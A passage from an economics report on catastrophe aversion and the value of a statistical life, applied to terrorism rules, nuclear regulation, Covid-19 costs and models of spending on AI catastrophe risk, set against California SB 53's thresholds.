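In the first, a plant has only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people about once in 4,500 years. The plant breaks the limit, although it causes 0.011 expected deaths a year. A second plant could have many accidents, killing anywhere from one to 1,000 people. It passes because it stays just below the limit at every death toll, yet it causes about 0.075 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many. Catastrophe aversion can't justify this result, because with a = 2 the second plant is about 36 times as bad as the first.

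The second example uses a mathematical result from Evans and Verlander, that following such a line amounts to judging each system by its worst point. For a slope of 1, that means multiplying each death toll by the frequency of accidents at least as deadly and taking the highest product. Suppose a regulator has to choose between two designs for a chemical plant:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
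| Possible accident | Kills 10, once in 1,000 years | Kills 100, once in 11,000 years |
| Worst point | 0.0100 | 0.0091 |
| Worst point after adding a pipeline that would kill 100, once in 20,000 years | 0.0105 | 0.0141 |

B is better without the pipeline, but A is better if both designs need it. A regulator who followed the line would reverse her choice because of a pipeline that adds the same danger to both designs.

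Evans and Verlander propose choosing the option with the lowest average harm instead. Someone averse to catastrophes can still use their method by measuring harm as N^a, where N is the number of deaths and a is above 1. Hans Bohnenblust and Paul Slovic suggested in 1998 that analysts could multiply this weighted number of deaths by the VSL, which would make catastrophe aversion a correction to the VSL.

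British regulators also give large accidents extra weight in a less formal way. Companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guidance on major hazard sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, quotes its view that these judgments should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the railway inspectorate's rule of thumb. The inspectorate used a ratio of cost to benefit of one or two where passengers faced little individual risk and a disaster wasn't a concern. The ratio rose to three if there was some risk of wider social harm, and to between three and ten if individual risk was high.

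British Rail built a premium into the official value. From 1994 it used the road figure of £715,330 for accidents such as a passenger falling from a platform, and £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where many people were at risk and had little control, or where the existing risk was high. It based the higher value on the judgment of experienced decision-makers about six factors, including dread, blame and the potential for catastrophe, so it never measured how much of the premium was for large death tolls alone.

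### What people say about large accidents

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground, which runs the city's metro, commissioned research on how to value its passengers' safety. For that research, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes held focus groups in 1994 with 222 people who travelled by both Underground and car. They asked whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, while 67% disagreed and 13% were neutral. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but some of those who disagreed may have thought the two equally bad.

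In a second question, participants chose between two safety schemes with the same cost, one preventing 25 to 30 deaths in large accidents over 25 years and the other preventing the same number in small accidents. Of the participants, 23% preferred the large-accident scheme, 46% preferred the small-accident scheme, and 31% thought them equally good. Some doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because each has a unique and unpredictable cause. Their answers therefore partly reflect doubts about the scheme, not only how bad they thought the deaths would be.

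The researchers then asked how many deaths each scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. On average, preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The team later decided that this was a bad way to average the answers. If half of a group values A twice as much as B and the other half values B twice as much as A, the ratios of A's value to B's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and make A look more valuable. But the ratio of B's value to A's also averages 1.25, which makes B look more valuable. The team's later method avoids this by giving each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction of 1, then comparing the average scores. That method lowers the ratio to 0.79, so the same 222 people's answers imply either almost no difference or a discount of about a fifth for deaths in large accidents,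 depending on how they are averaged.

A British survey of 130 people in 1998 had a similar result. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety, and respondents valued preventing a rail death at 0.83 times as much as preventing a road death. Since 2003, British officials have used the same value for both.

In the United States, *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argued against the common view that a is above 1. The researchers asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300, and more than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents.

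In their review, Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on choices about other people's lives and classify 13 as catastrophe accepting, three as catastrophe averse and three as mixed. Rheinberger's own 2010 experiment on road accidents put the exponent a at 0.84. At that value, 50 deaths in one accident would be as bad as about 27 separate deaths. Most of that is extrapolation, because the experiment described only one to six deaths a year. Participants said afterwards that officials were accountable for repeated small accidents, but that a rare large one was more like chance.

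### How much weight the surveys can bear

The count of 13 to three probably overstates how relaxed people are about large death tolls. One of the 13 results comes from an experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, who told 53 people about 100 islanders at risk from a fatal disease. Participants could give everyone the same small dose of a serum, leaving each with a 10% chance of dying, or give double doses to half the islanders, leaving that half with a 5% chance and the rest with 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths was ten. All but one participant chose equal doses.

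The review counts the preference for equal doses as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses give a slightly wider spread of death tolls. But the variance, a measure of spread, is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, a difference too small for anyone to notice. The participants almost certainly chose equal doses because they were fairer. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched people's choices almost perfectly.

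Preferences also depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly leave 200 alive and 400 dead, and another has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, which avoids the worst disaster. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option. Such easily changed preferences make it hard to derive a reliable value for *a*.

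Some results do show catastrophe aversion. In one study, 22 senior French officials responsible for local safety were strongly averse to large accidents. In another, people choosing between ways of generating electricity gave more weight to how many people a nuclear accident could kill than to how unlikely it was. A Swedish survey found that the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person, while administrators split evenly, with about 40% on each side and the rest indifferent. People who might be blamed, and people thinking about an unfamiliar technology they can't control, seem more worried about a large death toll. AI resembles nuclear power more than driving in those respects, but none of the 19 results is about AI.

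People may also care about who is responsible rather than how many die. In two surveys reported in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010) found that people valued preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system more than preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own recklessness. Someone who felt the same about AI might value preventing a death caused by a developer's negligence more than preventing a death in a car crash, even if each incident killed one person.

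A survey that Kip Viscusi published in 2009 suggests that people don't value preventing deaths more highly just because many happen at once. A nationally representative sample of Americans chose between policies that would prevent deaths from terrorism, natural disasters and traffic accidents. They valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, and about twice as highly as preventing a death in a natural disaster. Terrorist attacks and natural disasters can both kill many people at once, and car crashes rarely do, so traffic deaths should have come last if the size of the death toll mattered in itself.

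Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that no formula based only on the number of deaths can measure an accident's effect on society, because an accident can also be a sign of trouble to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it frightened the public and led to tighter regulation. By this reasoning, an AI system that escaped its developer's control and injured one person could matter more than a familiar kind of industrial accident that killed 50. California's requirement that developers report such an injury reflects this, unlike its casualty threshold.

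### Fair risks and shared fates

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, not whether they ought to prefer it. With a = 2, harm is the square of the number of deaths, so the first death in an accident adds 1 to the harm and the fiftieth adds 99. A woman at risk of dying alone in a car crash could fairly object that she would lose as much as someone killed alongside 49 others. If a government with a fixed budget gives large accidents extra weight, it must leave unprotected some people it could have saved from small ones.

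In 1980, Ralph Keeney showed that avoiding catastrophes can also conflict with spreading risk fairly. Suppose Ann is certain to die from some hazard and Ben is safe, so exactly one person will die. It would be fairer to give each of them a 50% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths would still be one. But if their risks are independent, there is now a 25% chance that both will die. In larger groups too, making independent risks more equal widens the spread of possible death tolls when the expected number of deaths is fixed, so a government that distributes risk more fairly also raises the chance of a large disaster.

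Keeney's result assumes that one person's death doesn't make another's more likely, which is false for a pathogen released with an AI model's help. Rheinberger and Treich report that the conflict remains in some cases where people's risks are linked, if moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one doesn't make their risks less correlated.

Marc Fleurbaey, another economist, gave a reason in 2010 to prefer that people share the same fate. Suppose a coin toss decides what happens to Ann and Ben:

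| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Separate fates | Ann lives, Ben dies | Ben lives, Ann dies |

A coin toss could decide which of two people dies, or whether both die or both live. Each person has a 50% chance of dying in either case, and the expected number of deaths is one. Fleurbaey scores each outcome by the equal level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the actual, possibly unequal, one. If a survivor has a wellbeing of 1 and a dead person has 0, the average when only one dies is 0.5, but someone who dislikes inequality would score that outcome lower, for example at 0.25. Separate fates then always score 0.25, while a shared fate scores either 1 or 0, an average of 0.5, so the shared fate is better by this measure.

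Schelling had made a similar point about grief. He thought that if a family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective but nobody knows which, they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of dying is the same as if they split up, but flying together almost removes the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others.

Fleurbaey's argument matters only when a disaster could kill a large share of the population, so it makes little difference at the scale of California's threshold. The formula that gives 0.25 in the example scores a population by the square of the share who survive. For 39 million Californians, 50 deaths would lower the score 50 times as much as one death would, to within one part in a million. Inequality between survivors and victims is almost the same whether one Californian dies or 50 do.

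The best reasons for catastrophe aversion also apply mainly to much larger disasters. Rheinberger and Treich point out that an extreme event could destroy the institutions that help people recover, such as courts and insurers. Sunstein's example involves 200 million deaths, and a country that lost that many people might not function. An accident that killed 50 people would be terrible for their families, and perhaps for one town, but hospitals, courts and governments would keep working. A government could therefore reasonably give each death extra weight when millions of people die at once, but not when 50 do.

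Most of the usual ways of adding up people's welfare don't support either side. Plain utilitarianism, which adds everyone's wellbeing, treats Ann and Ben's shared and separate fates as equally good, and so do common methods that give priority to people who are worse off. To distinguish the two, a method has to let the value of saving one person depend on how others fare. Many scholars dislike that feature because whether a policy is worthwhile could then depend on people it doesn't affect.

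### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found a different problem with multiplication, which affects the largest disasters. In 2015 they asked what share of its consumption a society would permanently give up to avert each of several catastrophes, and showed that these shares can't simply be added.

Suppose a society would give up 50% of its consumption to avert catastrophe A alone, or 20% to avert catastrophe B alone. Adding these gives 70%. But with a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), Martin and Pindyck's method adds the quantity w/(1 − w), where w is the share given up:

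0.5/0.5 + 0.2/0.8 = 1.25

The share that gives 1.25 is 1.25/2.25, so the society would give up about 56% of its consumption to avert both. Once it has averted A, it would give up only about 11% of its consumption to avert B, down from 20%. The share falls because A could have made people poor, and a loss from B hurts people more when they are poor.

This can change which projects are worth doing. If averting A costs 10% of consumption and averting B costs 15%, each project is worthwhile on its own. But after averting A, the society should not avert B, because it would pay only 11% of consumption for something that costs 15%. An analyst who evaluated the projects separately would wrongly approve both.

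A later paper by Martin and Pindyck deals with lost lives as well as lost consumption. They convert a large loss of life into an equally bad fall in consumption, using the VSL to set the rate of conversion. They estimate that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Part of that comes from the risk of economic collapse, and the risk of a pandemic in turn raises what people would pay to avoid economic losses. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper on whether the economic benefits of AI justify a risk of extinction, Jones (2023) cites both of their papers as work on how the VSL can be used to value avoiding catastrophes.

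Jones's figures show why multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths isn't enough. He takes a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. At that rate, losing 1% of the population is about as bad as everyone losing 6% of their consumption, and losing 20% would be as bad as everyone losing 125%, which is impossible. The VSL therefore fails when a society faces mass death, just as it does when one person faces near-certain death.

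None of this matters much for 50 deaths. Valued at the VSL, they come to less than 0.01% of what Americans consume in a year, and shares that small can be added with almost no error.

### The correction at 50 deaths

If N deaths do N^a times as much harm as one death, each death in an accident that kills 50 people counts for 50^(a − 1) times the VSL. The table shows how sensitive this multiplier is to a.

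| Value of a | Separate deaths that would be as bad as 50 at once | Adjusted VSL per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (Rheinberger's estimate for road accidents) | 27 | $7.6 million |
| 1 (standard cost-benefit analysis) | 50 | $14.2 million |
| 1.09 | 71 | $20.2 million |
| 1.2 | 109 | $31 million |
| 2 | 2,500 | $710 million |

SB 53 counts 51 deaths as a catastrophe only if they happen in a single incident, which could reflect catastrophe aversion. It may also just reflect the fact that ordinary criminal and liability law already deals with single deaths. Even if legislators did want to give large losses extra weight, they might have done so for property as well as people, and the same extra weight on both would cancel out of the ratio of dollars to deaths.

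If a is 1.09, California's $20 million matches the VSL almost exactly after allowing for catastrophe aversion, but if a is 0.84, as Rheinberger's work suggests, the ratio is more than two and a half times too high. Surveys can't distinguish between values as close as 1 and 1.09, and researchers don't agree on whether a is above or below 1.

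## Where the value is applied to disasters all the same

American officials have applied the VSL to catastrophes for decades, including in rules against terrorism and decisions about nuclear safety. Economists have used it to estimate the cost of Covid-19 and to work out how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster. Some of these applications account for large risks and large death tolls much better than others.

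### Break-even analysis

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has to weigh the costs and benefits of its major rules, but nobody can say with confidence how likely a terrorist attack is, or how much less likely a new rule would make it. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) explain in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* that DHS therefore often uses break-even analysis. Its economists calculate how far a rule would have to reduce the risk of attack for its benefits to equal its costs, and officials then judge whether the rule is likely to achieve that reduction.

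Take a made-up attack that would kill 50 people and destroy $300 million of property, and a rule that costs $50 million a year:

1. At the Department of Transportation's VSL, the deaths come to 50 × $14.2 million = $710 million.
2. Adding the property gives a total loss of $1.01 billion.
3. Dividing that by the yearly cost gives about 20, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 20 years.

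DHS used a version of this method for its Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, which set out the documents that people from nearby countries need when they enter the United States by land. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a report by an American research organisation, considered the available data and methods inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the rule. It combined break-even analysis with a computer model of terrorism risk. In DHS's own analysis from 2008, the damage from the existing risk broke down as follows:

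| Type of damage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths, at a value similar to EPA's | $2.7 billion |
| Non-fatal harm to health | $0.1 billion to $1.2 billion |
| Property damage and business disruption | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $4.1 billion to $5.2 billion |

The rule would therefore have had to cut the risk by 1.9% to 2.4% for every $100 million it cost, provided that the cost and the damage cover the same length of time. The true damage may be much higher, because the data focused on insured losses and nobody put a figure on public fear.

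The method suits the VSL fairly well, because the risk to any one traveller or resident is tiny. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a risk reduction can affect what people would pay for it, but they leave this effect out because the chance of dying in an attack is so uncertain. DHS's method is also catastrophe neutral, so an attack that kills 500 people counts ten times as much as one that kills 50.

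The main weakness of break-even analysis is that officials have to guess whether a rule will reach the break-even point. They can also count the same attack twice. If two rules each need to prevent one attack every 20 years to break even, but terrorists would only attempt one in that time, the rules can't both be worthwhile.

Agencies have used break-even analysis outside counterterrorism too. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* covers more than 20 rules from 2007 to 2009. In these rules, agencies often compared health benefits directly with costs, but some used the VSL to find a break-even point or to rule out an option.

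### A higher value for terrorism

Robinson and colleagues studied whether a death from terrorism should have a higher value than other deaths. They did the research partly under a contract with US Customs and Border Protection, a DHS agency.

They started from a wage study that Kip Viscusi published in 2004. Terrorism and workplace accidents both tend to kill people of working age, and to kill them quickly, so a wage study seemed a reasonable source. After adjusting for inflation and rising incomes, they arrived at a value of $6.5 million per statistical life in 2008 dollars, with a range of $5.1 million to $8.2 million.

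Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 surveys on whether people value avoiding some kinds of death more than others. Several found no difference, and most found that people valued avoiding a more frightening death less than twice as much as avoiding an ordinary one. Only two found much higher ratios, one for fires in public places and rail accidents and the other for nuclear power. Robinson and colleagues concluded that dread, lack of control and uncertainty might raise the appropriate value for deaths from terrorism, possibly doubling it.

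Doubling the current VSL would give $28.4 million per death, well above California's threshold ratio. In the travel rule, it would raise the total damage to between $6.8 billion and $7.9 billion, so each $100 million of cost would require cutting the risk by only 1.3% to 1.5%. But the surveys are weak support for doubling, because only one of the 15 asked about terrorism, and that one, Viscusi's 2009 survey, found almost no premium over traffic deaths.

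Such a premium would apply equally to an attack that killed one person and one that killed a thousand, so it wouldn't amount to catastrophe aversion. Robinson and colleagues also thought general fear might be one of the most important effects of an attack. They recommended valuing it separately because it may not rise in proportion to the number of deaths. By 2024, according to Houser and Sunstein, DHS was using the Department of Transportation's general value.

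### The price of a radiation dose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the VSL to put a price on radiation exposure. It measures a group's exposure by adding up everyone's dose in rem, a unit of radiation, to get a total in person-rem. The total is 1,000 person-rem whether 1,000 people receive one rem each or 10,000 people receive a tenth of a rem each.

In its 2022 revision of *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, the Commission multiplied a VSL of $9.0 million by the estimated chance that one rem will eventually cause a fatal cancer:

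$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220 per person-rem

It rounded this to $5,200 per person-rem. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose people nearby to a total of a million person-rem. The expected dose is 10 person-rem a year, so preventing the accident would be worth about $52,000 a year, plus the value of any property saved.

That accident would eventually kill about 580 people. The Commission remarked on public attitudes to severe accidents in 1975, but its price per person-rem includes no premium for a disaster, so ten expected person-rem from a meltdown count the same as ten person-rem from a routine leak.

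The conversion works only for low doses. Someone who received 1,000 rem at once would almost certainly die within weeks, but multiplying 1,000 by 0.00058 gives only a 58% chance of death. An analyst has to count such early deaths separately.

### Covid-19

In October 2020, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*. They expected 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million.

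| Cost | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lost economic output | $7.6 trillion | 47% |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | 27% |
| Long-term damage to survivors' health | $2.6 trillion | 16% |
| Damage to mental health | $1.6 trillion | 10% |
| Total | $16.1 trillion | 100% |

The country later recorded more than 1.2 million deaths. At $7 million each, those deaths alone would come to $8.4 trillion.

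The individual risks were much larger here than in the travel rule. If 625,000 of 330 million Americans die, the average risk is about 1 in 530, and valuing each death at $7 million implies that each person would pay about $13,000 to avoid that risk. The risk was also far higher for old people than for young people.

In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (2020), James Hammitt found that the rate at which people trade money for safety falls only modestly until the payment becomes a large share of their income. His model predicts that an average person would spend more than half her income to reduce her risk of dying that year by 1 in 100. Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by the same risk gives $100,000, which is more than most people earn in a year and overstates what they would pay.

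Hammitt thought the victims' ages were another reason the standard VSL might be too high for Covid-19, since older people had fewer years to gain. If a VSL of $10 million is spread evenly over 40 remaining years, someone with ten years left would have a VSL of only $2.5 million. But economists don't agree that each year of life is worth the same. Robinson and colleagues cite a 2007 finding by an EPA advisory panel that the evidence was too weak to support either a VSL that varies with age or a constant value per year of life.

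In *What Should We Spend to Save Lives in a Pandemic?* (2020), Matthew Adler objected to using the VSL for the pandemic at all, arguing that it gives more weight to people with more money. Agencies avoid this by using one average for everyone, but the average no longer represents what each person would pay, which was the reason for using the VSL.

Adler would replace it with a social welfare function, which estimates how well off each person would be under each policy and combines the results into one score. Suppose a lockdown costs everyone $2,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts that loss equally for a person with $20,000 and a person with $200,000. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, the poorer person loses about ten times as much wellbeing.

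A social welfare function also avoids the problem of large risks. It counts the wellbeing a person would lose by dying, so analysts don't have to apply a rate that holds only for small risks to large ones. But someone has to decide how to measure wellbeing and compare it between people. That choice is controversial for a government agency, which may be why agencies have kept the VSL.

### Jones's model of AI risk

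In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the VSL to the chance that AI kills everyone. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which he puts at about $85,000. But the payment protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and if people spread it over 20 years, it would be $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP per person.

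He supports the idea by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. He acknowledges that the comparison has many limits, including that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. She chooses her safety spending, x, to maximise:

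u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here y is her income, c is her consumption and u(c) is the utility she gets from it. V is the utility of the rest of her life, β discounts it because it comes later, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. She should keep spending on safety until the utility she loses by consuming one dollar less equals the utility she gains from the added safety.

The VSL enters through V, which Jones sets so that the rest of an average American's life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. The curve of u deals with one problem of large risks. Each further dollar the person gives up hurts her more than the last, so she never spends more than she has.

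Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. A share φ of it can be removed, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

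With these assumptions, the model's answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
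| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk from 0% to 2% and a value of life from $5 million to $15 million. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the published chapter, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

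The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to produce it, because by the model's own figures people would pay well over twice what the extra safety was worth to them. Average consumption in the model is $56,000 a year, and 15.8% of that for ten years is about $88,000 per person. This spending lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life.

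The problem appears to be one of units. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the model treats ten years of income as one unit but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best baseline choice satisfies:

e^(6.93s) = 4.2(1 − s)²

Both sides equal about 3 when s is 0.158. The 4.2 is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, where 0.005 is the removable risk and 122 is the discounted value of the life remaining after ten years, in years of consumption. Income, however, is measured in ten-year units. In those units the value of remaining life is 12.2, and 4.2 becomes 0.42. The left side is then always larger than the right, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations seem to use the same units as the original calculation, so their average is probably too high as well.

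Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile. The zero result assumes that removing half of the removable risk takes a year's GDP, roughly $31 trillion for the United States, but the first few billion dollars might reduce risk much more per dollar. Jones's simpler calculation also holds, since a VSL of $10 million still implies paying about $100,000 per person to remove a 1% risk completely, though Hammitt's work suggests people would pay somewhat less.

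Jones's baseline counts only the value each person places on her own survival, so it gives the end of humanity no weight beyond the individual deaths. When Jones includes future people, he adds a generation as large as the present one and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American today.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals that conflict with people's, would harm humans. It argues that economists should also ask what such a system would gain by harming or helping humans.

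In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people become more impatient when extinction is more likely, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. In Jones's model, doubling the risk increases spending. The results may differ because spending can remove much of the added risk in his model. A risk that nobody can reduce only makes the future less likely to arrive, and so less worth saving for.

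### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Many people who worry about human extinction emphasise the enormous number of future people who would never live. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices that most citizens would reject. They argue that the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules already support spending much more on preventing catastrophes:

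1. They take estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 3% for one caused by an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
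3. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

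The benefits would be more than 20 times the cost with the department's central value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

They use the VSL within its proper range, because the programme makes only a small difference to each American's chance of dying, even though the catastrophe would kill billions. At $7 million a life, a reduction of 0.055 percentage points is worth $3,850 per person, a modest share of a decade's income. In their main calculation they value preventing a death in a catastrophe the same as preventing any other death, although they suggest that death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might deserve a higher value because it would be especially unpleasant.

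Like DHS, they could have calculated how much the programme must reduce the risk to break even, which is about 0.062 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 1,600. They defend their figure of 1 in 1,000 by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the world and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more space. Their conclusion depends on the 1 in 1,000 guess at least as much as on the VSL.

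The guess also explains much of the difference from Jones. In his baseline, spending about $31 trillion reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce it by 0.1 points. Each dollar in their estimate reduces risk about 30 times as much, partly because they include pandemics and nuclear war. They allot at most $10 billion of the programme to AI, so its overall benefits are a poor guide to what AI safety alone is worth.

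A forum post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies their method to AI separately, using predictions from a 2022 tournament with more than 200 forecasters. The superforecasters, who had strong records of prediction, gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. At $7 million a life, a 1% relative reduction in that chance would be worth up to about $8 billion to the United States. Subject experts put the chance at 5%, which would make the same relative reduction worth about seven times as much. The result therefore depends heavily on the forecast, and the author hadn't checked the workings.

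Shulman and Thornley's argument is stronger for pandemics, because they can use history instead of forecasts about unprecedented events. Outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century. Cutler and Summers put the cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such an outbreak from 1% to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% of that, or $32 billion a year. The programme's pandemic measures would cost less.

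### Whether the official figure speaks for the public

Critics of these arguments object that the official VSL matches neither what governments spend nor what the public wants. American health researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 for each extra year of healthy life that a treatment provides, and Britain's health service uses £20,000 to £30,000. Both limits imply that a typical life is worth much less than $10 million.

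Shulman and Thornley reply that the American limit has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it since the mid-1990s. At $100,000 a year, which roughly corrects for inflation and growth, they find that the risk reduction from their programme would be worth about $412 billion, barely more than the programme costs. At $50,000, it would be worth half as much and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

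They argue that governments spend too little, so low spending doesn't refute them. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. If officials use one value of life for roads and act as if it were far lower for pandemics, they could become consistent by spending more on pandemics.

The objection about public attitudes is harder to answer. Shulman and Thornley say their policy would be democratically acceptable partly because cost-benefit analysis rests on what citizens are willing to pay. But the American VSL comes mainly from wages in dangerous jobs. A roofer who wants higher wages for the risk of falling may not want to pay higher taxes to prevent a disaster he doesn't expect to see.

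Shulman and Thornley themselves expect little public demand for the programme. They think this is because global catastrophes are hard to imagine, and because anyone who campaigns against one bears much of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. Both explanations are reasonable, but even people who understood the risks perfectly might pay less to avoid them than their wages suggest.

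Shulman and Thornley would base government spending on benefits to future generations on what citizens would willingly pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. They want advocates to persuade citizens to value these benefits more, and the government to spend only as much as citizens support.

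### Changes in risk

DHS, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Jones, and Shulman and Thornley all use the VSL to decide whether to make a disaster less likely, comparing the world with a safety measure to the world without it. Cutler and Summers added up the cost of a pandemic already under way, but their total becomes useful for policy when someone multiplies it by a change in the chance of another pandemic, as Shulman and Thornley did.

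Pricing the disaster itself makes much less sense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the economic impact of human extinction at $543.5 trillion. That is the midpoint between $600 trillion, based on the legal scholar Richard Posner's assumption of $50,000 a life, and $487 trillion, the world's total wealth. At Jones's $10 million a life, 8 billion deaths would come to $80,000 trillion, more than 160 times that wealth. Nobody could pay that, but at the same value per life, removing a one in a million chance of extinction would be worth $10 a person, which people could easily afford.

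California's thresholds also describe a completed disaster, with no probability or safety measure to compare. An economist using break-even analysis on an AI accident with 51 deaths and $1 billion of damage would not need the $20 million ratio. She would value the deaths at $724 million, add the damage, and then ask what a precaution cost and how much it reduced the chance of the accident.

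## What the comparison can still show

An economist can also use the VSL as a rough check on whether SB 53's two thresholds are consistent, by pricing 50 deaths and comparing the total with $1 billion of damage. The check works only if both amounts are measured on the same basis.

### Making the two sides comparable

Anyone making the comparison has to separate deaths from injuries, since the VSL covers only deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, 50 deaths come to $710 million, and 50 injuries of the grade the department calls "serious" come to about $75 million. The law's phrase "serious injury" could also cover worse grades, and 50 injuries come to $189 million if they are "severe" and $421 million if they are "critical".

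The fractions behind these sums have barely changed in years. The US Department of Transportation (2011) was already using them, and *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still does. Before applying them, FMCSA has to convert the injury grades in crash data into medical ones. Anyone pricing the injuries in an AI incident would have to convert the wording of a statute into medical grades in the same way.

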